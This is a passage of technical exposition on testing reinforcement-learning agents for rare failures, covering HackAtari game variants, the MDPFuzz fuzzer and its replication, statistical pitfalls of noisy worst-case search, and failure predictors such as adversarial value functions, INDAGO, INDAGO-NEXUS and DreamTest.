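Experiments with Atari games suggest one explanation for why an agent might fail in a simple maze after succeeding in complicated ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) presents HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 altered versions of over 33 games. The games' source code isn't public, so the team changes values in the console's memory while a game runs. Most of the changes make the game easier or leave its difficulty alone. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the cars stand still.

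In their Pong example, the computer's paddle originally moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so its height is a good guide to the ball's. In the altered version, that paddle stays still whenever the ball is heading for the agent. The change would hardly matter to a human player, but agents trained on the original game had learned to infer the ball's position from the opponent's, and they played worse once the two no longer matched. Researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a rule that worked throughout training for a reason that has little to do with the task. A common tool for inspecting networks, which highlights the parts of the picture that influence the agent, did not reveal the problem because it highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for an agent that had understood the game.

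The team tested agents from several training algorithms on 17 games and about 30 variations, with 30 episodes per game for each agent. All the algorithms lost a significant part of their score on the variations. The team also recruited about 130 people for a comparison on 15 games, with one variation each. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and its variation for another 15. People improved on the variations of 13 games, usually by a wide margin, but did slightly worse on one and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, whose maze had a new layout. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard training methods, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15.

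That last figure doesn't estimate how often a random simplification would hurt an agent's performance, because the researchers chose the 15 variations partly for being ones on which most agents did worse. IMPALA's agents still averaged above expert human scores across the larger set of variations, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's title. The agents had also trained on one fixed version of each game, so every variation differed from what they had trained on, whereas the maze agents had trained on generated mazes of many shapes. The human comparison does show that the altered games weren't simply harder.

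Agents that receive a list of objects and positions instead of raw pixels coped better. Colour changes hardly affected them, and one kind, which chooses actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% of its performance on 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to the game rules still made these agents do much worse.

Delfosse and colleagues designed HackAtari's variations by hand rather than searching for them. Their result suggests that a search should be able to remove things from the environment, because a program that can only add walls, cars or sharper bends will never find a failure that appears when something is missing. The result also shows a limit of Prior Random Testing, which starts with the conditions people consider hardest. People asked for the hardest version of Freeway would not suggest stopping the traffic, so the method would not start with that change.

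### Fuzzing an agent

In fuzzing, a related technique from software testing, a program keeps a pool of inputs, mutates them, and checks for crashes. Pang and colleagues adapted it to decision-making agents in *MDPFuzz* (2021), one of the methods that lost to random testing on Cart Pole in the comparison by Lin and colleagues. MDPFuzz's inputs are the initial states of episodes, and it uses two guides to choose which to mutate and which to keep.

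One guide is sensitivity. The program runs the agent from a state s, then from a slightly shifted state s + Δs, and takes the absolute difference between the two rewards. A large difference suggests that small changes matter a great deal there. The other guide is coverage, a measure of how familiar the resulting episode looks. MDPFuzz fits two Gaussian mixture models (sums of bell-shaped distributions) to earlier episodes, one to single states and one to pairs of successive states. For an episode with states s₀, s₁, …, s_{M−1}, it computes the density

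d = p(s₀) × ∏ p(s_t, s_{t+1}) / p(s_t),

with the product running over all successive pairs. A low d means that the agent went through a sequence of states unlike those already seen. The search then runs as follows:

1. Fill the pool with randomly drawn initial states, and record the reward, sensitivity and coverage of each.
2. Pick a state from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity.
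3. Mutate it and run the agent from the result.
4. If the agent fails, save the mutated state as a failure.
5. If the agent doesn't fail, add the mutated state to the pool when it earned less reward than its parent, or when d is below a threshold τ.
6. Go back to step 2 until the time runs out.

The program doesn't put failures back into the pool, so it doesn't keep making small variations of a crash it has already found. It has to run an extra episode for each new member of the pool to measure that member's sensitivity.

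Pang and colleagues tested the coverage guide by switching it off. On ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, the version without the guide found hardly any new crashes after the first four hours, while the full version found 37 more in the following eight. Both started with the same pool, and the full version also visited a wider range of states, so the guide appeared to work.

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, came to the opposite conclusion, that the coverage model doesn't help to find faults. They wrote their own implementation, ran it on the four original tasks and three new ones, and tried different settings of the coverage model's three parameters, which the original evaluation had not explored. They confirmed that MDPFuzz finds failures, but in most cases the version without the coverage model found more.

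They had started from the original code and found serious problems in it. In a task where several agents navigate together, the program stored references to the initial states instead of copies. The stored states therefore changed as episodes ran, and the pool filled with states in which the episode was already over. For the same task, the code computed the shifted states for the sensitivity measurement but never used them. In a two-legged walking task, about 20% of the mutations left the state unchanged. The released code may differ from the code behind the original results, since Pang and colleagues said they had later modified it for testing and debugging. The re-implementation doesn't contain these bugs, so it avoids that uncertainty.

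The comparison version was also at a disadvantage because it spent time computing coverage that it didn't use. Pang and colleagues suggested making it by changing only the rule for keeping states, which leaves the coverage calculations in place. These aren't trivial, since an episode of M steps requires 1 + 2M densities. The original campaigns ran for twelve hours each, so a program that does this extra work in the same time will run fewer episodes.

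The guide might do harm even when implemented correctly, because it rewards novelty, and a new kind of episode may be perfectly safe. A pool full of unusual but safe episodes leaves the program less time for those where the reward is falling. The threshold is also hard to set, because d is a product with one factor per step and so depends strongly on the length of the episode. The released code capped each factor at 1. If every factor were 0.95, then ignoring the first term, an episode of 50 steps would have d ≈ 0.08 and one of 100 steps d ≈ 0.006. With τ = 0.01, the value Pang and colleagues say they used, the program would count the longer episode as new and the shorter one as familiar, even though the steps in both were equally ordinary.

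Sensitivity can also be unreliable when episodes involve chance. MDPFuzz assumes a deterministic agent, but two of the original tasks had randomness in the environment. In the driving simulator CARLA, the direction a car takes at an intersection is random, and the tester can't control it. Two runs from the same state may then earn very different rewards, and MDPFuzz will treat the state as sensitive even though the difference came from chance.

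### When the worst score is bad luck

Noise can mislead every method in this section, because a search selects extreme scores and some scores are extreme by chance. Suppose a tester runs three episodes on each of 1,000 candidates, and the agent has a 10% chance of failing each episode, whichever candidate it faces. The chance that it fails all three episodes on a given candidate is 0.1³, or 0.001, so the tester should expect one candidate with three failures. The agent will seem to always fail on that candidate, even though its true failure rate there is 10%, the same as on the other 999.

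More episodes per candidate make the error smaller, but slowly. The table shows how bad the worst-looking of the 1,000 candidates will typically appear.

| Episodes per candidate | Episodes in total | Failures | Apparent failure rate | Candidates expected to do at least this badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,000 | 3 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 5 | 50% | 1.6 |
| 30 | 30,000 | 9 | 30% | 2.0 |
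| 100 | 100,000 | 20 | 20% | 2.0 |

Even after 100,000 episodes, the winner seems to fail twice as often as it really does. A solution that needs fewer episodes is to run the winner again on fresh ones and estimate its failure rate from those alone. The old episodes can't count because the tester chose this candidate for having failed in them. Thirty new episodes would produce about three failures, so the winner would no longer look catastrophic.

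In practice, the search may also have found a maze that is actually hard for the agent. If the candidates include one extra maze that defeats the agent 90% of the time, the agent will fail all three trials on it with a probability of 73%. A candidate with three failures out of three is then genuine only about 42% of the time, so the tester should re-run more than the single top candidate. The agent will fail at least twice on about 28 of the ordinary candidates. Running 20 new episodes on each of these and on the genuine one takes fewer than 600 episodes and almost always distinguishes the genuine one from the rest. If the tester then picks a candidate for its score in this second round, the reported figure should come from a third set of episodes.

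Noisy scores can also stall a local search. If the search keeps a configuration whose measured reward was, by chance, far too low, accurate scores from its neighbours won't beat it, and the search stays there until the restart. Running the current configuration again in every round prevents this.

Another way to remove the noise is to fix the random seed, the number that determines all the chance events in an episode, as Lin and colleagues did. But with a fixed seed, the agent would fail on about 100 of the 1,000 candidates every time the tester ran them, even though it would pass 90% of episodes on each under other seeds. Such a failure only shows that the agent fails on that configuration with that seed. To estimate f(x), the tester has to run the configuration with new seeds.

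### When every score is the same

A search can also fail because the scores don't differ enough. If the only result of an episode is pass or fail, and the agent nearly always passes, then nearly every candidate has a perfect score. Local search then chooses between mutated copies at random. The elite in the cross-entropy method is an arbitrary tenth of the draws. In Bayesian optimisation, the predicted reward is about the same everywhere, so the program picks whatever lies farthest from earlier tests. This only spreads the tests out, which simpler methods can do with less computation.

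The invented agent from earlier sections shows how flat the signal can be. It fails 10% of the time on one configuration in a thousand and once in a million episodes on the rest. Suppose some of the rest fail ten times as often as their neighbours, or once in 100,000 episodes. These might lead towards the hard region, but the tester would need about 100,000 episodes on one of them to see a single failure. Repeating episodes on each configuration helps against noise, but here it slightly delays the first failure. Random testing takes about 9,900 episodes on average to find one with a single episode per configuration, and about 11,000 with three. Until the first failure, it's better to keep trying new configurations.

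Rewards don't help guide the search if every success earns the same amount, as in Cart Pole. MDPFuzz then measures a state's sensitivity as zero unless one of the two runs it compares fails. A mutated state that passes can't earn less than a parent that passed, so the rule that keeps low-reward states never applies. Only the coverage guide, which didn't help in the replication, still adds states to the pool. This is consistent with MDPFuzz doing worse than random testing on Cart Pole.

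The obvious remedy is a graded score, such as the smallest distance between the car and the wall or the largest angle the pole reached. *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* uses a graded reward, in which an agent that needs 100 steps to reach the goal earns 0.86 and one that needs 600 earns 0.17. A search can use these differences to move towards mazes where the agent almost runs out of time. But a long route takes many steps even for a perfect agent, so the search may collect mazes with long routes, while the failures Ruderman and colleagues found were in simple mazes.

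A graded score helps only if the environments where the agent nearly fails are close to those where it fails, and some failures are isolated points surrounded by environments where the agent succeeds comfortably. Uesato and colleagues instead learn from the failures of weaker versions of the agent, which fail far more often.

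## Learning from training failures which configurations are dangerous

During an agent's training, a program can log every configuration and how the episode ended. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on such a log to predict which configurations are dangerous, then tested the trained agent on those predicted to be most dangerous.

Kohli and colleagues call this network an adversarial value function, or AVF. It predicts how likely the agent is to fail from a given situation, much as an ordinary value function predicts how much reward the agent will collect. For a configuration x, the AVF returns an estimate f̂(x) of the failure probability f(x) without running an episode. The humanoid episodes took about 2.5 seconds each (77 hours for 110,000 of them), and a small network can rate thousands of configurations in the time one episode takes.

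### Where the examples come from

Training an AVF on the finished agent alone is impractical because the agent hardly ever fails. The network would be fitted to the results of random configurations, with 1 for each failure and 0 for each success, and it can't learn what failures look like without examples. Collecting 100 failures of the median humanoid would take about 11 million episodes, or more than ten months at the speed of the original experiments. Someone who only wanted to find one failure would have it before the AVF could be trained.

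Uesato and colleagues instead use what they call a continuation approach. In numerical optimisation, continuation means solving an easy version of a problem first and using the solution as a starting point for harder versions. Here, the easy problem is to predict the failures of a weak agent, which fails often, and the hard problem is to predict the failures of the finished agent.

Every training episode t supplies three pieces of data, (x_t, θ_t, c_t). The first is the configuration and the last is the outcome, 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The middle one, θ_t, describes the agent at that moment by its stage of training and its exploration noise, the random variation that a training algorithm adds to an agent's actions so that it tries new things. The network takes x and θ as inputs. The standard way to train it is to minimise the cross-entropy loss

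L = −mean[c ln f̂(x, θ) + (1 − c) ln(1 − f̂(x, θ))],

which is large when the network gave a low probability to what actually happened. To test the finished agent, the tester sets θ to the last stage of training and to the noise level the agent will have in deployment.

Without θ, the network couldn't distinguish a hard track from an easy one that the agent encountered early in training. Noise causes a similar confusion, because a training failure may come from a random action and have little to do with the configuration, as Biagiola and Tonella (2023) point out in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*. Still, θ is a crude description of a policy, because two versions of an agent from neighbouring stages of training, with the same noise, can behave quite differently.

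Failures logged early in training don't show which configurations are hard, because the agent still acts almost at random and fails nearly everywhere. Uesato and colleagues discarded the early data for this reason, but a tester who discards too much is left with few failures. Biagiola and Tonella tried nine cut-offs, discarding between the first 5% and the first 80% of episodes. Their best classifiers came from discarding the first 50% in a parking task, 10% in a humanoid task and 30% in a driving task. *CoachNet* (2021) describes a failure predictor that also uses the continuation approach and is trained only after the agent has reached a set level of performance.

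### Why the order matters more than the level

Uesato and colleagues use a simple case to explain why old failures can help. Suppose the failure probability is a product of two factors,

f(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ),

where g(x) measures how hard the configuration is and h(θ) how weak the agent is. Take two race tracks with g = 0.5 and g = 0.005, an early agent with h = 0.8 and a finished agent with h = 0.001. Their failure probabilities are:

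| | Hard track | Easy track |
|---|---|---|
| Early agent | 40% | 0.4% |
| Finished agent | 0.05% | 0.0005% |

Both agents fail 100 times as often on the hard track as on the easy one, but the difference takes far fewer episodes to detect with the early agent. In fifty episodes on each track, the early agent would fail about 20 times on the hard track and most likely never on the easy one. The finished agent would fail on average once in 2,000 episodes on the hard track and once in 200,000 on the easy one.

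Now suppose the network learns g correctly but misjudges h for the finished agent, and predicts failure rates of 20% and 0.2%. Both predictions are 400 times too high. A search that runs the agent on the track with the highest prediction still picks the hard track, because an error that leaves the order of the configurations unchanged doesn't affect the choice. This is fortunate, since a log with few late failures says little about h for the finished agent. (A tester can also use the predictor to estimate p and to choose between agents, as a later section explains, and for that the ratios between predictions matter too.)

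The search works as long as the configurations most dangerous for the older agents are also among the most dangerous for the finished one, even if the failure probability doesn't split exactly this way.

### The search, and how many candidates to draw

With a trained predictor, the search goes like this:

1. Draw n configurations from P_X.
2. Compute f̂ for each, with θ set to the finished agent's values.
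3. Run the agent on the configuration with the highest prediction.
4. If the agent passes, draw n new configurations and repeat.

The search draws candidates from P_X instead of maximising f̂ over the whole configuration space, because f̂ is only an approximation and its maximum may well lie where the network is most wrong, perhaps on a track unlike any in the training log. Maximising a neural network exactly is also impractical. Sampling from P_X keeps the tests among configurations that ordinary testing could produce, and drawing new candidates each round keeps the search from running the same configuration repeatedly.

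In the invented example from earlier sections, the agent fails 10% of the time on the hard configurations, which make up one in a thousand draws, and almost never on the rest. Suppose the predictor ranks every hard configuration above all the others. With n = 1,000, the chance that a batch contains at least one hard configuration is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. The agent fails in 6.3% of the test episodes, so the tester needs about 16 episodes on average to see a failure. With n = 10,000, nearly every batch contains a hard configuration, and the average falls to 10, compared with about 9,900 for random testing.

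The average can't fall below 10 episodes, because even with a perfect predictor, the agent fails at most 10% of the time on a hard configuration. Raising n from 1,000 to 10,000 candidates saves about six episodes but takes some 84,000 extra predictions. If an episode lasts 2.5 seconds, as for the humanoid, the larger n saves time only if drawing and rating a candidate takes less than about 0.17 milliseconds.

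A large n can make the search much less effective if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose the predictor gives its highest ratings to a group of harmless configurations that make up one in 10,000 draws, and ranks everything else correctly. The table shows the average number of episodes to the first failure.

| n | Batches with a hard configuration | Perfect predictor | Flawed predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
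| 1 | 0.1% | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| 10 | 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 105 | 106 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 16 | 17 |
| 10,000 | nearly all | 10 | 27 |
| 100,000 | nearly all | 10 | 180,000 |

At n = 1,000, the flaw hardly matters, because most batches contain none of the wrongly rated configurations. At n = 100,000, nearly every batch contains at least one, so the tester runs the agent on harmless configurations almost every time and does far worse than random testing. A moderate n makes the search rely less on the very top of the ranking, where a few bad predictions can do the most harm. If the agent passes many high-rated tests in a row, lowering n is a sensible first step.

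### What the search achieved in 2018

Uesato and colleagues tested the method on five agents in each of two tasks, driving and humanoid control. The first two rows show the median number of episodes needed to find a failure.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| AVF search | 5 | 33 |
| Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Speed-up in episodes | 198 | 3,100 |
| Speed-up in time, including training the predictor | 27 | 61 |

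The speed-ups weren't calculated by dividing the medians, which would give 200 and about 3,300. The medians also don't show how much the agents differed. Random testing needed over 60% more episodes for the most reliable humanoid than for the median one.

The speed-up in time is much smaller because training the humanoid predictor took 70 minutes according to the main text, or 50 according to an appendix. At 2.5 seconds per episode, the 33 test episodes take less than a minute and a half. The tester trains the predictor only once, so the advantage grows with the number of failures sought. Random testing would take about 770 hours to find ten failures of the median humanoid. The AVF search would take about 84 minutes, some 550 times faster, assuming 70 minutes of training and 33 episodes for each failure.

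An agent's failure rate, p, limits these speed-ups. Random testing needs 1/p episodes on average to find a failure, and no search can find one in less than one episode, so the speed-up can't exceed 1/p. For the median driving agent, this limit is 1,000. The method can therefore help most with very reliable agents, provided their training logs still contain enough relevant failures.

### Independent tests

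Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tested the method on a simulated car that has to brake for an obstacle 100 metres ahead. In the first task, only the car's initial speed varies. In the second, the road also has a patch whose friction, size and location vary. To find 100 failures, random testing needed an average of 10,738 episodes per failure in the first task and 22,252 in the second, while the AVF search needed 6 and 36. Training the predictor took four to five minutes. It was trained on the last 300 of the agent's 5,000 training episodes for the first task and the last 5,000 of 15,000 for the second.

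The result on the first task is less impressive than it looks, because a tester could easily think of trying the fastest cars without a neural network. The reduction by a factor of about 600 in the second task is better evidence for the method, because a high speed there may be safe or dangerous depending on the patch.

Biagiola and Tonella got much smaller gains. They trained agents for parking, humanoid walking and driving, then used each method to choose 100 configurations and counted how many made the agent fail. In their version of the AVF search, which they call sampling, the program drew random candidates for a fixed time and kept the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. The table gives averages over ten repetitions. Precision is the share of predicted failures that were real, and recall is the share of real failures that the network predicted.

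| Task | Failures per 100, random | Failures per 100, AVF search | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 1 | 13 | 24% | 17% |
| Humanoid | 1 | 1 | 62% | 48% |
| Driving | 1 | 5 | 25% | 12% |

The set-up explains some of the difference from the earlier results. If about one random configuration in a hundred makes the agent fail, no search can do much more than 100 times better than random testing. The logs were also much shorter. The parking agent trained for 8,789 episodes, compared with roughly 275,000 for the 2018 humanoid. After the researchers removed the first 30% of the data, each log contained only 194 to 270 failures. For humanoid and driving, they ran every configuration ten times and counted it as a failure only if the agent failed more than half the time. By that rule, a configuration with a 40% failure probability would count as a failure only about one time in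 six.

The humanoid result is odd because the predictor with the best precision and recall brought no visible gain. This may be because precision and recall were measured on data from the training log, with only the first 5% of episodes removed. A network can score well on such data by predicting the failures of much weaker agents. Biagiola and Tonella also mention that the humanoid's performance dropped for a while after the initial phase of training, so many of the logged failures may come from a period when the agent behaved unlike the finished one.

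They conclude from the experiments that training failures are informative about the finished agent's failures. The parking and driving results support this. For the humanoid, however, the AVF search averaged one failure per 100, the same as random testing, so that result doesn't show that the search gained anything.

A search can also find more failures without finding more kinds of failure. When Biagiola and Tonella grouped the failing parking configurations by similarity, all the failures the AVF search found in each repetition fell into a single group. A search that always picks the configuration with the highest prediction tends to return to the same part of the configuration space. This is enough for a tester who needs one failure, but the developers who have to repair the agent will want to see the other kinds.

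### Replaying old failures

A simpler way to use the log is to rerun the finished agent on every configuration where it failed during training. Uesato and colleagues call this prioritised replay and compare their method with it. Replay needs no predictor and takes only one episode per recorded failure.

Replaying the configurations in which an agent failed during training can miss all of its remaining failures, because the agent kept training afterwards and may have learned to handle those configurations. Vardhan and Sztipanovits say that a well-trained agent generally passes when a tester replays its old failures. Suppose a car once crashed on bends with radii of 10 and 14 metres and has since learned to take both, but still crashes at 12. Replay would test only the 10- and 14-metre bends and find no failure. A predictor that has learned from the two crashes that tight bends are dangerous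 can give the 12-metre bend a high risk rating if that bend is among the candidates for testing.

The list of training failures may also contain nothing from the region where the finished agent fails. If that region makes up one in a million draws from P_X, there is a 76% chance that none of 275,000 training episodes came from it. A predictor would have no examples from the region either, but it may still rank the region as high-risk if the agent had trouble with similar configurations.

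Biagiola and Tonella tested replay on a second set of agents. To make replay difficult, they simplified the training environments so that the finished agents would cope with their old failures. In parking, for example, they removed all the parked cars. Out of 100 replayed configurations, the finished agent failed on 1 in parking, 1 in humanoid walking and 2 in driving, compared with 1, 1 and 0 for random testing. Replay can therefore be nearly useless, though the experiment doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary agents.

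In other cases, replay works well. Xu and colleagues re-ran logged configurations with the finished agents. Judging from their counts, the agents still failed on about 40% of the old failures in parking and humanoid balance, and on about 60% in road driving. Replaying a few hundred episodes is therefore a reasonable first step before training a predictor. If the agent passes all of them, the tester has learned little about p. The agent had a chance to learn from these configurations, and they aren't a random sample from P_X, so the 3/n bound doesn't apply.

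### When old and new agents fail differently

The AVF search assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to those of its earlier versions. There is good reason to expect this, because a sharp bend leaves any driver less room for error, and successive versions of an agent share a network design and a training history. But training can also replace one weakness with another. An early version may crash in bends because it steers badly, while the finished agent takes bends well but drives too fast to stop at the end of a long straight. A predictor trained mostly on the early version's crashes would then rate long straights as safe.

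The re-runs by Xu and colleagues are a rough check on the assumption. The finished humanoid fell on about 41% of the configurations logged as failures and about 4% of those logged as passes, so the logged failures were about ten times as likely to make it fall. The ratio was similar in driving and above 80 in parking. These figures come from single runs, so some of the changes in outcome are due to chance, but the old and new failures are clearly related. In parking and humanoid balance, the finished agent no longer failed on more than half of the logged failures, a problem that matters for the later predictors in the next section.

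The assumption is less safe when training is unsteady. Vardhan and Sztipanovits found that the quality of the predictor varied a great deal between training runs, which they attributed to policies getting worse as well as better during training. They tried to smooth the learning by controlling how much each update could change the policy, but this made little difference. However, the search still found the 2018 humanoid's failures quickly, even though the humanoid's reliability also rose and fell between saved versions.

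Before running any new episodes, a tester can check whether early failures help predict later ones by training a predictor on the first 80% of the log and using it to rank the configurations in the last 20% by predicted risk of failure. If the late failures rank no higher than the late passes, there is little reason to think that a predictor trained on the full log will rank the finished agent's failures correctly. The held-out episodes have to come from the end of the log, because a test on a random sample would mostly measure how well the predictor predicts the failures of earlier versions of the agent.

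During the search, the first sign that the predictor isn't working is that the agent passes a long series of tests on configurations rated likely to cause failure. This could also happen because the agent is very reliable. If the tester has also run random tests and the agent failed one, the predictor's rating for that configuration can help show which explanation is right. A low rating means that the agent has at least one kind of failure that the predictor doesn't detect.

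A predictor that is only partly wrong is harder to notice. The search may quickly find one familiar kind of failure and so seem to work, while configurations that cause a new kind, which appeared late in training, get moderate ratings and are never tested. Even a configuration rated above 99% of all draws has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of ranking first in its batch of 1,000.

Mixing in some random tests reduces this risk. A tester who alternates between the AVF search and random testing needs at most about twice as many episodes as the better of the two would need alone, even if the predictor is useless. If none of the random tests fail, the 3/n bound still holds, with n counting only the random tests.

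Vardhan and Sztipanovits tried a different combination on their braking car. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the configurations of old failures and drew new tests from it. Used alone, this method took an average of 3,991 episodes to find each failure in the first task and 4 in the second. They attribute the first figure to training data that lay far from the finished agent's failures. The AVF search alone took 6 and 36. When they alternated between the two methods and added each failure that the AVF search found to the mixture model's data, the averages were 3 and 5. These are averages over 100 failures, so part of the gain comes from failures found earlier in the same search, and a tester looking for a first failure should expect a somewhat smaller gain.

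## Searching on a learned model instead of the simulator

The AVF search can choose only among configurations that P_X produces. A tester can also change a configuration step by step to raise its predicted risk, then run the agent only on the few resulting configurations with the highest predicted risk. Testers call a predictor used this way a surrogate model because it stands in for the simulator during the search.

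### Turning pass or fail into a score

A reliable agent passes almost everywhere, and when every test is a pass, the results don't indicate where to search next. A surrogate gives each configuration a predicted risk of failure between 0 and 1. Suppose the training log contains crashes on bends with radii of 10 and 12 metres and passes on bends of 20 and 30 metres. The finished agent passes at both 18 and 16 metres, so the simulator gives the same result for both. A network trained on the log will probably predict a higher risk for the 16-metre bend, so a search for higher risk would try 14 and 13 metres next, where the agent may crash.

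The surrogate that Xu and colleagues built also takes only about a millisecond to score a configuration. Unlike most simulators, a neural network has a gradient that the search can follow.

Testers commonly use the score for ranking, genetic search, or hill climbing. Ranking works like the AVF search, except that the tester runs the agent on several of the highest-scoring configurations from one large pool. Genetic search and hill climbing are the evolutionary and local searches described earlier, but they use the surrogate's prediction instead of the agent's measured reward.

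Genetic search and hill climbing can reach configurations that P_X would almost never produce, but they also tend to find configurations that the surrogate wrongly rates as dangerous. One safeguard is to average the predictions of an ensemble of ten separately trained networks. Each network makes different mistakes, so a configuration that all ten rate as dangerous is less likely to be one network's error.

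Surrogates of this kind existed before researchers used them on trained agents. Engineers had fitted polynomials and Gaussian processes to driving simulation results, and *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* used a deep network to generate varied environments with fewer simulations.

### INDAGO

Biagiola and Tonella built this kind of search into INDAGO, a tool they published in 2023 and tested on the parking, humanoid and driving agents of the previous section. Its surrogate is a small network that takes a configuration as input and predicts pass or fail.

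Failures are rare in the log, so training gives them more weight. Removing the first 30% of the parking log leaves 206 failures among about 6,150 episodes, and each failure then counts about 29 times as much as a pass. With these weights, the network's output is no longer a probability. A perfectly trained network would output 0.5 for a configuration on which the agent fails only about 3% of the time. This does no harm because the search uses only the order of the scores.

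If the log contains too few failures even for that, INDAGO can learn from near misses instead. A second set of agents had only 17 usable failures in parking and 13 in driving, so Biagiola and Tonella trained the network to predict a graded measure, which was the length of the episode in parking and the car's greatest distance from the centre of the road in driving.

INDAGO's hill climber starts from a random configuration or one where the agent failed during training. It excludes any change that breaks the environment's rules, such as putting a parked car in the goal slot. The search lasts 5 seconds for the parking and humanoid tasks and 30 seconds for the driving task. The tester runs the agent only after the search ends, on the final configuration.

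The program can choose which number to alter either at random or by saliency. To use saliency, it computes the derivative of the surrogate's output with respect to each input, then changes the input with the largest derivative in the direction that raises the predicted risk. Suppose an agent once failed to park in slot 20 beside an occupied slot 19 and has since learned to do it. If the largest derivative belongs to the car's heading, the program turns the car, and the agent may fail again when it starts facing away from the slot. Saliency makes less sense for an input such as the goal slot, which the network receives as a single number even though slot 11 needn't be halfway in difficulty between slots 10 and 12.

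Biagiola and Tonella report that INDAGO found 50% more failing configurations overall than the AVF search, and that the agents' behaviour in those failures was 74% more diverse. However, some of INDAGO's settings start from failures in the log, and the count didn't exclude failures already there.

### INDAGO-NEXUS

A search that only maximises predicted risk does not favour tests that reveal different kinds of failure. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) introduced INDAGO-NEXUS, which extends INDAGO with a second objective, the distance between a candidate and the tests chosen so far.

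With two objectives, there is usually no single best candidate. Suppose candidate A has a predicted risk of 0.95 and a distance of 1, B has 0.90 and 6, C has 0.40 and 7, and D has 0.80 and 5. B is better than D on both objectives, so the program can discard D. A, B and C form the Pareto front, because none of them beats another on both objectives. B is the front's knee point, because moving from B to either A or C gains little on one objective and loses much on the other.

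The search goes like this:

1. Fill a population of 50 with configurations from the training failures.
2. Score each one for predicted risk and for distance from the archive, which is the list of tests already chosen.
3. Breed new candidates by combining parents and mutating the offspring by saliency, and keep the best according to both objectives.
4. When the Pareto front stops improving, or after 50 generations, add one candidate from it to the archive.
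5. Start again with a new population until the archive is full, then run the agent on everything in it.

The table compares it with INDAGO's genetic search. The figures are medians over 50 repetitions. A kind of failure is a cluster of failing episodes in which the agent moved similarly.

| | INDAGO | INDAGO-NEXUS |
|---|---|---|
| Parking, failures | 14.5 | 10 |
| Parking, kinds of failure | 5 | 7 |
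| Driving, kinds of failure | 3 | 5.5 |
| Humanoid, failures | 2 | 1 |
| Humanoid, kinds of failure | 1 | 1 |

In parking, searching with the second objective found more kinds of failure but fewer failures in total. In at least half of INDAGO's repetitions on parking, all the failing configurations belonged to a single cluster. The second objective brought no gain on the humanoid.

Bartlett and colleagues conclude that choosing the knee point consistently works better than choosing the candidate with the highest predicted risk. Their parking results support this, since choosing the knee point revealed 7 kinds of failure and choosing the highest-risk candidate revealed 3 or 4. In driving, however, choosing the highest-risk candidate did slightly better, with 6 kinds against 5 or 5.5 for the knee point.

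The paper also reports that INDAGO-NEXUS reached its first failure 18% to 67% sooner than INDAGO. This comparison is hard to interpret because INDAGO always searches until a time limit expires, so its times probably reflect that limit. In parking, the middle half of its times spanned only 0.03 around a median of 150.5, whereas the time needed to find a failure by chance would vary much more.

### DreamTest

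The surrogates described so far read only the starting configuration. *Surrogate Reloaded* (van den Wildenberg, 2025) named this as a weakness of INDAGO's network and proposed a network designed for sequences instead. The training log usually records every observation, action and reward in each episode. DreamTest, Xu and colleagues' method, uses these records to train a world model, a network that predicts how an episode unfolds step by step. To score a configuration, DreamTest uses the model to generate whole episodes, which the paper calls imagined episodes.

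An imagined episode starts from the configuration c and proceeds like this:

1. One network turns c into an initial hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the situation.
2. An action model predicts what the agent would do in that state.
3. The world model computes the next state from the current one, the predicted action and c, with some random variation. Because it receives c at every step, the shape of a coming bend remains available to it.
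4. Two further predictors estimate d_t, the chance that the episode ends at this step, and y_t, the chance that such an ending would be a failure.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches a time limit.

The score weights each failure prediction by the probability that the episode ends at that moment:

s = Σ S_{t−1} d_t y_t, with S_t = (1 − d_1)(1 − d_2)…(1 − d_t) and S_0 = 1.

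S_t is the chance that the episode is still running after step t, and any leftover probability goes to the final step. Suppose an imagined episode has three steps, with d = 0.1 and 0.5 for the first two and y = 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3. The weights are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, so the score is 0.02 + 0.405 + 0.135 = 0.56. DreamTest averages this score over several imagined episodes for the same configuration.

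The model is trained on logged episodes. At each step it receives the real observation and predicts the next observation, reward and action, and whether the episode ends. The failure predictor learns only from final steps, since a car that crashes may have been driving well a hundred steps earlier. The trained model runs without real observations, so training also penalises differences between the state the model infers with an observation and the state it predicts without one.

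The action model imitates the behaviour in the log, so DreamTest never runs the agent during the search. But the log comes from many versions of the agent, most of them weaker than the finished one. Xu and colleagues propose using the real policy in future work.

### How well the surrogates rank failures

Xu and colleagues compared DreamTest with INDAGO's network and four simpler models, all tuned with the same number of trials. They ran the finished agent on held-out configurations to see which ones caused failure, then scored how well each model had ranked them. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average share of real failures among the top-ranked configurations as the tester goes down the list. A random ranking scores the same as the failure rate, and a perfect one scores 1.

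| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.128 |
| INDAGO's network | 0.061 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| Polynomial model | 0.049 | 0.177 | 0.304 |
| DreamTest | 0.120 | 0.198 | 0.422 |

DreamTest's lead over the polynomial on the humanoid isn't statistically significant. The polynomial, a much simpler model, ranked failures better than INDAGO's network on two of the three tasks. DreamTest also had the highest average on five other sets of unusual configurations, such as roads with more curves and parking slots missing from the training data.

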